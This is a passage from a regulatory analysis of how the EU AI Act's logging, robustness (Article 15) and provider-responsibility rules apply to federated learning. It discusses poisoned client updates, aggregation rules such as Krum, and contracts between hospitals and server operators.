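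The case for logging is stronger when training continues after release. Suppose hospitals retrain a diagnostic model every month while doctors are using it, and the server switches from Multi-Krum to plain averaging. If the switch changes the model enough to count as a substantial modification, the logs should help identify the modification. Even then, the operator might log the new model's behaviour and leave out the aggregation rule used to train it.

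Draft standards do not close this gap. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarises two of them. EN 18229-1, a European draft meant to support the Act, refers to ISO/IEC DIS 24970, an international draft on AI logging. Under the international draft, routine operation, automatic monitoring and human intervention each trigger a log entry. The entries cover errors and fallback mechanisms, among other things. A federation needs this kind of information when its server replaces Krum with averaging after an error, but VDE's summary mentions neither training rounds nor aggregation rules.

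This omission matters because, once the Commission has approved a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act. If the final version covers only systems in use, a provider could follow it completely without logging the aggregation rule.

Logs might also not be kept long enough. VDE explains that operators would need to store long term only the logs required for regulatory or legal purposes. A hospital that discovers years later that the model fails its patients may find that the record of when the rule excluded its updates is gone.

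Current practice has a similar gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, which is about how people and AI systems work together, lists the usual contents of logs as inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. A model version entry would show that a new model had replaced the old one, but not whose updates went into it.

### Whether "model poisoning" covers client updates

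The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, but its terms do not fit federated learning well. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training dataset and model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training".

A client that falsifies its labels is manipulating training data, so the first definition covers it. A client that writes its own update may leave the data untouched, and its update is not obviously a pre-trained component. That phrase more naturally describes a ready-made model that a developer obtains and builds on, though a lawyer could argue that each client trains a model locally and the server then uses it as a component in further training. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper, as in federated learning research, "model poisoning" means tampering with local updates on a client's device or on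 their way to the server.

The narrow definition may not matter much, since Nolte and colleagues read the article's list of attacks as incomplete. A more general sentence in the article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That clearly covers a criminal who breaks into a hospital's computer and sends false updates. A hospital that turns hostile after joining is harder to classify, because the federation authorised it to send updates, but not to send false ones.

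Byzantine clients can also be faulty without being malicious, and a separate paragraph covers errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues point out that its wording is stricter, because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. The standard for the same corrupted update could therefore depend on whether the sender intended harm.

Article 15 does not name any aggregation rule or require a robust one. The security measures it requires must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a provider with a very large federation could defend plain averaging with a limit on the size of each update. The July 2026 amendment also highlights that a system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity requirements for digital products counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

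The Supervisor's paper goes further into defences, explaining that detecting outliers among clients' updates can usually mitigate data poisoning. It distinguishes passive defences, in which the server combines updates in a way that limits the damage, from active ones, which test clients' models and remove the poisoned ones. It describes active defences as more promising. Its section on integrity does not name Krum, the median or any other rule, and does not recommend recording which rule the server used.

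Some of the paper's advice on data quality could harm clients with unusual data. In one suggested method, the server requests statistics about each client's data and uses them to decide whose model should count for more. The paper's rationale is that greater similarity between datasets gives more assurance of quality. A hospital that specialises in rare diseases could score badly even if its records were perfect. An operator who uses this method should put the resulting weights in the rule record so that the hospital can challenge them.

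### Who is responsible in a federation

Most of these duties fall on the "provider", broadly the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*, Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) examine who the provider is when the server controls the model and the clients control the data. EU data protection law allows two parties to be joint controllers, but the AI Act has no joint providers. They argue that both sides could fit the definition of provider, but that it should cover only the server operator, who would then carry full responsibility.

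This is a scholarly interpretation, but it suits the aggregation rule well because the operator chooses the rule and runs it. It works less well for the data because the operator would be responsible for the quality of records it cannot inspect.

Woisetschläger and colleagues propose binding terms that require clients to report what the operator needs to know, backed by technical checks. But if the terms are so strict that the operator dictates how clients handle their training data, data protection law may treat the operator as the controller of that data and the clients as processors working on its behalf.

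They see almost no room for client responsibility in a federation of phones, where each device holds little data and takes part only briefly. Hospitals could take some responsibility, since they already have procedures for keeping medical records and following regulations.

The same terms could require a rule record. The operator would promise to run the stated rule, announce changes and tell each hospital how often the server excluded it. The hospitals would promise to sign their updates and report their true number of records.

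The Act also requires a provider to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies models, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 25*). According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), this agreement should enable providers who depend on outside suppliers to meet their own obligations. If a provider hires a company to run the aggregation server, their agreement should therefore give the provider access to the rule, the settings and the logs. It is less clear whether a hospital that sends updates counts as a supplier.

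A hospital can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk model after release, for example by retraining it on its own patients' data. The original provider must then supply technical documentation and explain known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. If the aggregation rule regularly excluded hospitals with a certain kind of patient, the hospital would need to know that.

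Those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty to make a written agreement. An operator who downloads Flower may therefore have no contract that points out its defaults, and would have to notice on their own that Flower's version of Krum sets the number of malicious clients to zero by default.
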